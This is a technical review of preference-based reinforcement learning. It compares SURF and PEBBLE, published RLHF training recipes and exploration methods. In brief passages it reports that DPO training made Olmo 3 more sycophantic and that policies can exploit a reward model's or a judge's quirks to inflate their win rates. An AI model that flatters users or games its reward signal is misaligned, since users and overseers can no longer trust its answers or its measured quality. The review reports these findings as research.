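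The SURF paper also compared cropping with two ways of altering the recorded states. Multiplying the states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, though less than cropping did. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made PEBBLE worse. Some of a robot's measurements, such as the sine of a joint angle, can only lie between −1 and 1, and noise of that size pushes them outside this range. Cropping avoids this problem because the robot visited every state in a cropped clip. Combining cropping with either of the other methods brought no further gain.

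The weight λ affected performance more than the other settings, and Park and colleagues left it at 1 without tuning. Training with seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair gave slightly worse results than training with four, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to the unlabelled data.

SURF also worked from camera images, with an image-based algorithm in place of SAC. With 200 queries on Walker-walk, it performed about as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. These experiments needed gentler settings, with one unlabelled pair per labelled pair and a λ of 0.1 on two of the three tasks. Such settings would be hard to choose without access to the true reward, because there would be no score to compare them by.

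### Imperfect teachers

Lee and colleagues published B-Pref before SURF, so it does not test the newer method, but it shows which kinds of mistakes a pseudo-labelling system has to survive. Its imperfect teachers are variations on one formula. The teacher first computes a weighted total for each segment,

S = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t),

where r(t) is the true reward at step t, H is the length of the segment, and γ is at most 1. It then prefers segment 1 with probability

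exp(βS1) / (exp(βS0) + exp(βS1)).

The number β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. A very large β gives the perfect teacher, and a β of zero gives random answers. B-Pref's stochastic teacher has a β of 1, so it picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The teacher that answers 10% of queries wrongly does so regardless of how clear the comparison is. Lee and colleagues found that label smoothing, which trains the model towards softer targets than 0 and 1, was not effective against wrong labels.

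Random reversals undermine SURF's confidence threshold. If a teacher is wrong 10% of the time on every pair, a reward model that matched the teacher's reliability would never assign a preference a probability above 0.90, and no pseudo-label would pass the threshold. In practice, a large network trained on few labels probably fits the teacher's mistakes and makes overconfident predictions. Some of those mistakes then carry over into the pseudo-labels for pairs the teacher never saw.

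Cropping can be a problem when the teacher gives more weight to later steps. The short-sighted teacher in B-Pref has a γ of 0.9, so each step counts for 10% less than the one after it. In a 60-step segment, the last 15 steps carry about 80% of the weight, and SURF's shortest crops can remove all 15. If such a teacher preferred a clip for its ending, the system might train on the label without the steps that determined it. People who judge a clip by how it ends would cause the same problem.

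### Later comparisons with PEBBLE

Two papers from 2026 again compared SURF with PEBBLE, using both as baselines for their own work. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used an error-free teacher on six DMControl tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average return at the end of training, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF |
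|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 246 | 367 |
| Walker-stand | 154 | 293 |
| Cheetah-run | 464 | 496 |
| Quadruped-walk | 107 | 142 |
| Quadruped-run | 215 | 120 |
| Humanoid-stand | 30 | 5 |

SURF has the higher average on four tasks and the lower on two. The runs varied so much that most of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest gains are on the two walker tasks, which fits Park and colleagues' results, but no result here is close to a sixfold saving. Both methods fell far short of the maximum.

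Kharyal and colleagues also measured the learned rewards directly on three tasks. Their measure ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the learned reward ranks the agent's behaviour exactly as the true reward does. SURF scored higher than PEBBLE on Walker-walk (0.54 against 0.47), slightly lower on Cheetah-run (0.84 against 0.88) and clearly lower on Humanoid-stand (0.16 against 0.35). Neither agent learned to stand on the humanoid task, so the reward model probably had few good examples to learn from, and pseudo-labels cannot supply them.

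When some labels are wrong, SURF's record is worse on locomotion and better on manipulation. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) reversed 10% to 40% of the labels and again averaged results over five runs. The next table shows results at two of the four error rates, with the reversed labels chosen at random. The Meta-world figures are also returns, but on a much larger scale than DMControl's.

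| Task | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | SURF, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong | SURF, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 864 | 716 | 535 | 93 |
| Cheetah-run | 635 | 396 | 466 | 201 |
| Quadruped-walk | 268 | 201 | 130 | 105 |
| Sweep Into | 850 | 1,432 | 115 | 179 |
| Hammer | 2,478 | 2,080 | 437 | 1,016 |
| Button Press | 2,216 | 2,790 | 259 | 709 |

When labels were randomly reversed, SURF scored lower than PEBBLE on all three locomotion tasks at every error rate. On the manipulation tasks, SURF scored higher in eight of twelve comparisons. At a 40% error rate, PEBBLE scored higher on all three manipulation tasks, though both methods had largely failed at that rate. The manipulation results also vary widely between runs. For example, SURF's score of 1,432 on Sweep Into has a standard deviation of 1,452.

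Li and colleagues also tested seven less random kinds of error. Some teachers made mistakes on pairs of similar clips, and others on pairs that the reward model could hardly tell apart. Across all error types and rates, PEBBLE scored higher than SURF in 60 of 64 comparisons on Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. The two were nearly even on the four-legged robot, with PEBBLE ahead in 17 of 32, but neither got it to walk well. On Meta-world, SURF was ahead in 62 of 96.

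Li and colleagues suggest that SURF did badly on Cheetah-run because its pseudo-labels amplify the teacher's mistakes. This is plausible and fits the locomotion results, but it does not explain why SURF held up better on manipulation, where the error rates and the pseudo-labeling method were the same. The label budget may matter, since it was 1,000 to 4,000 labels for locomotion and 20,000 to 80,000 for manipulation. With more correct labels, the reward model may average out more of the teacher's mistakes before it starts reproducing them in pseudo-labels. Li and colleagues did not vary the budget, so their experiments cannot confirm this. Even their smallest budget is ten times the 100 labels in Park and colleagues' Walker-walk ablation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how SURF performs where labels are scarcest and its original gains were largest.

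A reward model's confidence can also be used to filter out labels. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select reliable labels for one another, on the assumption that labels that are hard to fit are more likely to be wrong. With 40% of labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely, and adding this filter raised the success rate to about 40%. SURF does not filter the teacher's answers in this way.

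*SENIOR* (2025) reduces the need for labels by choosing its queries differently and using preferences to guide exploration. It reports a success rate of nearly 100% on a door-locking task with 250 labels, where the methods it was compared with needed 1,000 or more. Its main comparison does not include SURF. Kharyal and colleagues had the teacher rate single clips on a scale instead of comparing pairs. Their method had a higher average return than SURF on all six tasks, although the teacher saw only half as many clips for the same budget. But the teacher's ratings came from the true return, on a scale that started with up to 17 grades, depending on the task. A rating on a 17-grade scale can carry about four bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one, and people are unlikely to rate clips so precisely.

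Neither Park and colleagues nor the two 2026 papers compared SURF with PEBBLE on human labels. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-based methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with people other than the authors. In their own study, eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. SURF's best results are therefore limited to settings with a few hundred labels or fewer and a teacher that never makes a mistake.

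## What published language-model training recipes use

Language-model developers have rarely had to work with only a few hundred labels, the amount that suits SURF best. None of seven published recipes from 2020 to 2026 reports any of the four control techniques in the form that PEBBLE or SURF uses. Several use methods with a similar purpose, and the newer ones save human labels in other ways, mostly by reusing existing datasets and using models to pick the better response.

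### Recipes built on new human labels

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries from labellers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services. The pairs mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the people who wrote the Reddit posts and several baseline systems. The researchers focused on improving the quality of the labels rather than reducing the number they needed. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. The labellers did so 77% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among the researchers.

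For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons and the whole set gave about 200,000 to 1.2 million. Ranking saves labelling time, but the resulting comparisons aren't independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry up to 36 bits. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data when all the comparisons were shuffled together. Putting every comparison from one prompt into the same batch solved the problem.

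*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used even more labels, with over a million human comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches averaging about 70,000. As the chat models improved, annotators rated more and more pairs as nearly equal. Labels on such pairs are close to random and do little to improve the reward model, so later labels were probably less useful than early ones.

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect alignment data, notes that Anthropic's 2022 work left out close calls, keeping only comparisons in which the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. Anthropic also trained its reward models first on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. This stage needed no paid labels because the communities' own votes served as the preference signal.

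For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of post-training (all training after pretraining) and collected new human comparisons in each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) does not give the total number of comparisons. Annotators compared responses from two models that Meta had trained on different data mixtures to make the pairs more varied. They could also edit the better response, which produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. In every round, the reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. Older comparisons were apparently still useful for learning what people prefer, but less suitable for training the policy directly.

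### Recipes with few or no new human labels

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' training data and code. It trains Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers to problems such as mathematics questions. The preference pairs in *Tulu 3* (2024) compare responses from the project's own SFT model with those from other language models, and a language model judges most of the pairs. Each of three model sizes has its own set of pairs.

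Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, follow the same three stages but obtain many of their preferences without a judge. Their method, Delta Learning, generates one response with a strong model and one with a weak model and treats the strong model's response as preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data included 125,000 such pairs, generated by Qwen models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, another 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the judge-free pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

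*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, gives one of the most detailed accounts of an RLHF stage among open recipes of 2026. It describes eight training stages, ending with RLHF, and the team collected no new human labels for any of them. For RLHF, they took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and ignored its labels. A ready-made reward model scored new responses from the policy, which was trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. On Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A language model judged the responses, so these win rates do not measure human preference directly.

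The fixed reward model limited which prompts the team could use. When Chang and colleagues tried more varied prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not score those responses reliably. In control, the usual remedy would be to collect new labels on the policy's current behaviour. The Amazon team instead chose easier prompts and put RLHF at the end so that the policy had less time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

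Rufus-Air's count of zero also excludes the labels used to train its reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained that model and related models on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million. In the first stage of their pipeline, people checked some pairs by hand, and language models labelled more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained the reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones, over eight iterations that produced about a million pairs. The second stage was fully automatic. It took tens of millions of pairs, already labelled with a preferred response, from public datasets, and kept a pair without other checks if the reward model was confident enough about it.

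The first stage also chose its pairs deliberately, as PEBBLE does. The number of similar pairs it looked for depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human-approved answer. The system looked for up to eight pairs when p was 0.5 or less, and 8(1 − p), rounded up, when p was higher. For example, it looked for four more pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.95. Language models then labelled the pairs, which suggests that choosing queries carefully can be worthwhile even when the judge is not human.

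NVIDIA's recipes mix old and new data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains its reward model on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety examples, and part of a public set of votes from the chatbot-comparison site Arena. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that dataset, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preference data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a reward model that takes written principles into account when it compares two responses. The developers ran several rounds of RLHF and could change the principles to target a different weakness in each round without retraining the reward model.

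*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, uses even less preference training. Its largest model learns five groups of skills by reinforcement learning, with verifiers scoring the outcomes. Two of the smaller models go through a brief preference stage to stop them repeating themselves, using preference pairs drawn from their own looping outputs.

### Uptake of the four techniques

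In the table, "partly" means the recipe achieves the technique's purpose in a different way. "Not reported" means the published recipe describes neither the technique nor a substitute for it.

| Recipe | Comparisons | Judge | Retraining of reward model | Reuse of old responses | Pre-exploration | Relabelling | Pseudo-labels | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | 64,832 | People | After each large batch | For the reward model | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
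| InstructGPT (2022) | About 0.2 to 1.2 million, from rankings | People | Repeatable; number not given | For the reward model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |
| *Llama 2* (2023) | Over 1 million | People | As batches arrived | For the reward model | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) | Total not given | People | In each of six rounds | For the reward model; DPO used recent batches | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |
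| *Tulu 3* (2024) | One set for each of three model sizes | Mostly a language model | No reward model in DPO | Fixed set of pairs | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Olmo 3* (2025) | 260,000 | A language model, or none | No reward model in DPO | Fixed set of pairs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Rufus-Air* (2026) | No new ones; 26 million behind its reward model | People and language models | Never | No | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | Not reported |

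Four recipes are marked "partly" for pre-exploration because they draw responses from several models, which makes the pairs more varied. No recipe rewards the policy for novelty before feedback begins. The KL penalty comes closest because it keeps responses varied, but it applies during training on the learned reward.

The two "partly" marks for augmentation are also generous. InstructGPT's rankings and Llama 3's edited responses both produce several training pairs from one labelling task, as SURF's automatic cropping does, but a person ranked or wrote every response in those pairs.

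Skywork's second stage is the closest these recipes come to pseudo-labeling. It uses the reward model's confidence to select which pairs go straight into the training data, much as SURF uses its threshold. However, Skywork's pairs already have a preference label from an earlier source, which the reward model only confirms, whereas SURF uses the reward model's own prediction as the label.

### How much the label budgets explain

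PEBBLE used 1,400 labels for simulated locomotion. Stiennon and colleagues had 46 times as many for one summarisation task, and Llama 2 had over 700 times as many as PEBBLE. The gap is smaller for robot-arm tasks, where B-Pref allowed up to 20,000 queries.

These totals exaggerate the difference, because a label budget in control covers one task, while a chat model has to handle thousands. Among the customer prompts in InstructGPT's dataset, 3.5% asked for classification and 1.9% for extracting information. If those shares held for all 33,000 prompts, about 1,150 were for classification and 630 for extraction. Each prompt came with a ranking of responses, and the reward model can generalize across tasks, so the budgets are still larger than in control, though not always enormous for any one kind of request.

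Cost is another part of the explanation. If a text comparison takes two minutes and the annotator earns $20 an hour, a million comparisons would take 33,000 hours and cost about $670,000. That is full-time work for 60 people over Llama 2's 14 weeks. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, the labels for one run cost more than the computing. If labels are a smaller share of the total cost, a developer has less reason to risk a lower-quality reward model to save some.

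Collecting human labels can delay a project even when it can easily pay for them. Llama 2's comparisons arrived over 98 days, while the Olmo 3 team needed about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its large reasoning model.

A large labelling budget probably also reduces the techniques' benefit, as SURF's smaller gains at higher budgets on Walker-walk suggest. This is a reasonable explanation for Meta's choices, but it works less well for the Allen Institute and Amazon, whose recipes avoid large-scale human labelling. Both had good reason to look for label-saving methods, but they chose AI preference labels, judge-free pairs and existing reward models, so a shortage of human labels was evidently not enough to bring the control techniques into use.

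Budgets also cannot explain why no recipe reports relabelling, because buying more labels does not stop old rewards from going out of date. The recipes avoid this problem because PPO and GRPO learn from fresh responses, DPO stores no rewards, and Rufus-Air's reward model never changes.

### What Kaufmann and colleagues document

The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues is a useful check because it covers both control and language models. Its list of advances since 2017 includes choosing or constructing informative queries, adapting preferences learned on earlier tasks to new ones, data augmentation and semi-supervised learning. The last two correspond to SURF's cropping and pseudo-labels. The survey's chapter on training reward models presents them as ways to use preference data more efficiently. The survey discusses text generators mostly under policy learning, where it covers treating a response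 as a single step and optimising directly from preferences.

This division matches the table, but it is weak evidence about language models because Kaufmann and colleagues say their survey focuses mainly on control. They also concentrate on methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal, so recipes such as Olmo 3's, which uses preferences generated by models, fall outside the survey's main scope.

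The survey also describes any system with a separate reward model as semi-supervised in a broad sense, since labelled episodes train the reward model and unlabelled ones train the policy. InstructGPT fits this description because its PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model scored the responses. Language-model developers therefore use unlabelled data on a large scale, but InstructGPT uses the reward model's outputs only to train the policy, whereas SURF also uses them to train the reward model itself.

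### Gaps in the published record

Closed laboratories publish little about how they train their current models, so the table omits the most capable systems. Some of these laboratories may use pseudo-labels or augmentation without saying so. Published accounts of openly released models have gaps too. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often read more like a system card, a developer's published summary of a model's tests and risks, than a recipe others could follow.

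The more a developer releases, the more strongly an omission from its recipe suggests that a technique was not used. The Olmo 3 team published its preference data and training code, so outsiders can check whether a step is absent. Meta's account of Llama 3 does not even give the number of comparisons, so the omission of a technique there is weaker evidence that Meta did not use it. A developer who tried SURF's methods on text and saw no gain might also well not mention it, although the Rufus-Air team did describe three unsuccessful choices of RLHF prompts.

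## Exploration in language-model RLHF

PEBBLE's agent explores before feedback because an untrained policy produces almost nothing worth comparing. By contrast, an SFT model that answers the same prompt twice usually writes two different, readable responses, and a labeller can say which is better. This is the simplest explanation of why no published recipe rewards the policy for novelty before labelling begins. But it is incomplete, because a model can write many different answers without ever writing the best one. Most research on exploration in language models is therefore about which responses to generate and which pairs to show the judge during labelling.

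### What pretraining already provides

An SFT model can give varied, readable answers largely because it was pretrained on human text. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) points out that a pretrained model encodes a lot of prior knowledge. For example, it can usually produce a syntactically valid program, even if the program is useless. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer the prompt instead of continuing it.

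Copying PEBBLE's entropy reward directly into language-model RLHF would probably do harm. A simulated robot in an unfamiliar pose still obeys the simulator's physics, so exploration teaches it something about moving its joints. Text has no comparable constraint, and nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token sequences from a 50,000-token vocabulary are gibberish. A policy rewarded only for unfamiliar sequences would drift away from coherent text, leaving the judge to compare pairs of incoherent samples.

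Researchers have tried a milder form of novelty reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict how the model's internal representation of a text will change when the policy adds the next token. The prediction error is an extra reward, which shrinks as the network becomes familiar with that kind of text. The policy gets no extra reward for choosing its most probable token. The usual reward model still scores the finished response, which discourages nonsense.

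Their results also show how varied the SFT model's summaries are at the start. The researchers sampled ten summaries of each Reddit post and measured the share of word sequences that were distinct, so a higher number means more variety.

| Policy | SFT model | Standard RLHF | Curiosity-driven RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
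| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Standard RLHF removed between a third and two thirds of the SFT model's variety. The curiosity reward restored between 8% and 51% of what was lost, and the reward model scored the summaries as highly as before or slightly higher. The SFT model was still the most varied of the three on this task, so a stage to create variety before RLHF would have added little.

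The curiosity reward does not save labels. The reward model trains on a fixed set of comparisons before the curiosity reward begins, so no judge labels the more varied responses. The loss of variety could still matter in recipes that collect new labels from each new policy, because later pairs would come from a narrower range of responses. Meta's practice of drawing responses from several models reduces this risk.

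### Coverage of the best responses

Variety helps only if it includes good responses. Foster and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

C = max π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x),

where π₀ is the starting model, π\* is the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty, and the maximum runs over all prompts x and responses y. Roughly, C is the number of responses one must draw from the starting model before a very good one turns up by chance.

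Suppose the best policy nearly always gives one particular proof. If the SFT model writes that proof once in 20 attempts, C is about 20, and a sample of 16 responses contains the proof 56% of the time. If the SFT model writes it once in a million attempts, C is about a million, and only one in roughly 60,000 such samples contains it. The model's answers may look equally fluent and varied in both cases.

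Most language-model training explores passively, which means that it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new responses. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier proof that passive online DPO, which collects new labels as the policy changes, can need a number of labels on the order of

min{C, exp(R/β)},

where R is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. An algorithm called XPO avoids this dependence on C by adding an exploration bonus to the DPO objective. So good coverage is not strictly necessary for saving labels.

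Saving computation requires a starting model that writes good responses often enough. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of samples that grows with C up to an exponential limit. In their proof, they hide one good response among many others. The algorithm can search blindly through policies or keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears, and both are slow if the starting model rarely writes it.

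SpannerSampling generates many responses from the starting model but asks for feedback only on pairs that differ in ways earlier feedback has not covered. More sampling therefore improves the search without requiring more labels. The paper that introduces it also proves that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, cannot match this combination of few labels and manageable computation.

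The proofs apply to a simplified model, equivalent to training only the last layer of a language model and freezing the rest. They also mostly assume that the judge gives each response a numerical reward, although the main algorithms extend to comparisons. Still, they clarify that pretraining can replace PEBBLE's early exploration stage on tasks where the model already produces good answers fairly often. If good answers are very rare, the model is closer to PEBBLE's untrained robot.

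### *Efficient Exploration at Scale*

The largest reported saving from exploration in language-model RLHF comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. The team compared four algorithms, starting from an SFT version of the nine-billion-parameter language model Gemma. They used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt.

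- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the SFT model, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects comparisons in rounds of 25,600, each time from the latest policy. After every round it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting weights, using all the comparisons so far.
- Online RLHF updates both networks after every 64 comparisons. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and shows the judge two of them at random.
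- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but chooses the two responses for which the reward model is least certain of the judge's preference.

All four train the policy in a similar way. For a response Y compared with a response Y′, the policy receives the signal

p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½,

where p is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent weights instead of the fixed SFT model.

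Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate only delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the policy lost later gains. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to every signal. If p is 0.73, the two responses receive +0.23 and −0.23 without the nudge. A nudge of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, changes these to +0.28 and −0.18. This probably helps because making a sampled response less likely shifts probability to text that the policy has not sampled, much of which may be worse. The nudge makes sampled responses more likely on average.

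### Choosing a query by uncertainty

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. The information-directed algorithm chooses among them using an ensemble of 100 small networks that take their input from the same nine-billion-parameter reward model. Each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. Training brings the members' predictions closer together on pairs similar to those already labelled, while the fixed random networks keep their predictions different on other pairs. The ensemble and its related components add less than 5% to the reward model's parameter count.

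For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the judge will prefer one response to the other. The algorithm selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Suppose half the members predict 0.9 for one pair and the other half predict 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.16. For another pair, every member predicts 0.5, so the variance is zero. The judge's answer is hard to predict in both cases, but a label on the first pair would show which half of the members was wrong, while a label on the second would improve their predictions little.

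In one of the team's examples, the task is to decide whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

This is much closer to PEBBLE's query selection, which also uses disagreement among reward models, than to PEBBLE's exploration stage. Exploration happens during feedback rather than before it, and depends on what is still uncertain about the reward given the labels so far. The policy writes 16 responses as usual, without being trained to seek novelty, and the algorithm picks two of them.

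### A tenfold saving and an extrapolation

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the SFT model's on 1,000 new prompts. If each comparison took a person two minutes, using 180,000 fewer labels would save about 6,000 hours of work. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on exploration had reported reducing the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts.

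The tenfold figure covers every difference between the full algorithm and offline RLHF, including fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge. Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and exploration with large gains, but they don't report how many labels exploration alone saves. The online algorithms also use more computation per label. For each label, they generate 32 responses, 16 to choose the query from and 16 for an additional policy update.

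The paper's more striking claim, that a million labels would do the work of a billion, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w of each algorithm after n labels, and extended both curves. With 200,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt, the experiments stop at 200,000 labels, so the offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the data. Small errors in b matter a great deal over that distance. Starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels, a thousandfold gain at a million requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring algorithm as for the offline one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain would be about 230.

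### A simulated judge

A reward model, rather than people, provided all the labels in these experiments. Google had trained it on human feedback, starting from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. Its labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, like those of B-Pref's stochastic teacher, but using a learned reward instead of a true one.

The simulator makes the task easier than it would be with people in at least two ways. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model being trained assumes, whereas human choices follow it only approximately. It also labels comparisons immediately. The algorithm updates after every 64 comparisons, so 20,000 labels require more than 300 rounds of generating, labelling and training, and human labellers would delay each one.

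A more serious problem is that the same simulator also scored the final policies. If a policy exploits a quirk in the simulator's preferences, its win rate rises even though people would see no improvement. An algorithm that learns those preferences faster could also learn the quirks faster. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be complex, as human ones are. That makes the learning problem more realistic but doesn't provide an independent check on the result.

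*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a win rate can mislead. Policies trained against a small, weak judge model often won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than ten points. The trade-off was milder with stronger judges, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is far stronger than the weak judge in that study. The tenfold saving is therefore good evidence of how quickly the algorithm learns one simulated judge's preferences, but weaker evidence of how many human labels it would save.

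### Disagreement over which pairs to label

Other recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether uncertainty is the best way to choose which responses to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated responses to each prompt from a pool of 30 open-weight models and estimated their quality with an ensemble. A language model then judged one pair per prompt. The best rules for selecting pairs matched or beat fixed methods of building a preference dataset with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

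Those rules favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, rather than simply the most uncertain pairs, following the idea behind the judge-free pairs in Olmo 3. Suppose the ensemble puts the probability that one response wins between 0.30 and 0.70 for one pair, and between 0.85 and 0.97 for another. A rule based purely on uncertainty picks the first pair because its range is wider. DeltaUCB, one of the two new rules, picks the second because its upper estimate is higher. In the team's tests, pairs chosen for large predicted differences made better training data than pairs chosen purely for uncertainty.

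The conflict comes partly from using the labels for different purposes. Melikidze and colleagues build a dataset whose pairs may be used to train the policy directly through DPO, which benefits from a clear contrast between good and bad responses. Asghari and colleagues use uncertain pairs to train the reward model, but they update the policy partly on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Their algorithm therefore also uses large differences in quality, but without collecting labels for them. These different purposes can't fully explain the conflict, because Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with large differences produced better reward models too.

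Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from actively selecting pairs instead of choosing them at random. They tested both methods by training four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs whose responses differed most in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a pretrained model's ordinary samples are already informative enough. This is the strongest form of the argument that pretraining can substitute for exploration.

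However, their rule was a weak test of exploration. It has no ensemble, so it cannot distinguish pairs that are hard to predict from pairs the model has not yet learned about. It also uses no separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues' attempts without one performed much worse than their online RLHF. The rule did help in one fragile setup, Gemma-2B with a judge specialised in safety. There, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. Oh and colleagues attribute the benefit to avoiding occasional collapses, and it was much smaller in stronger models.

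### Disagreement over exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus changes which responses the policy writes, so the policy can in principle reach good answers that ordinary sampling would miss. Most proposals follow the principle of optimism, treating an uncertain response as potentially very good until labels show otherwise. Theorists disagree about whether existing bonuses achieve this.

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a common exploration bonus has no useful effect. The bonus trains the reward model both to fit the labels and to raise the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve. The penalty favours text that the starting model already writes often, so raising the reward for that text is the easiest way to increase this value. They prove that, with the standard KL penalty, the bonus leads to the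 same set of policies as training without it. With several other penalties, it pulls the policy back towards the starting model. They propose a correction that gives more weight to rarely sampled responses, and report better results with it than with earlier bonuses.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) identifies a different fault in how some bonus methods choose pairs. Its example has three possible responses, one good and two equally bad. If early comparisons miss the good response, the bonus keeps favouring the bad ones, because their quality relative to the good one remains uncertain. But both responses in each query come from the current policy, so the judge keeps comparing one bad response with the other. Li and Yan prove that this happens with a probability of at least 16% and can last for exp(R/β)/2 rounds, which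 is about 240 million if R/β is 20. Always comparing against the starting model also fails when that model is poor, because the new response nearly always wins and the label carries little information. Li and Yan instead compare responses from two successive policies, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified problem with a fixed list of responses and no prompts.

By contrast, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) proves that a policy can learn efficiently with no bonus. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty prevents the best policy from making any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the starting model. The starting model therefore already has some chance of producing any response the best policy favours, and ordinary sampling will eventually find it. The total loss from imperfect policies grows only with the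 logarithm of the number of rounds.

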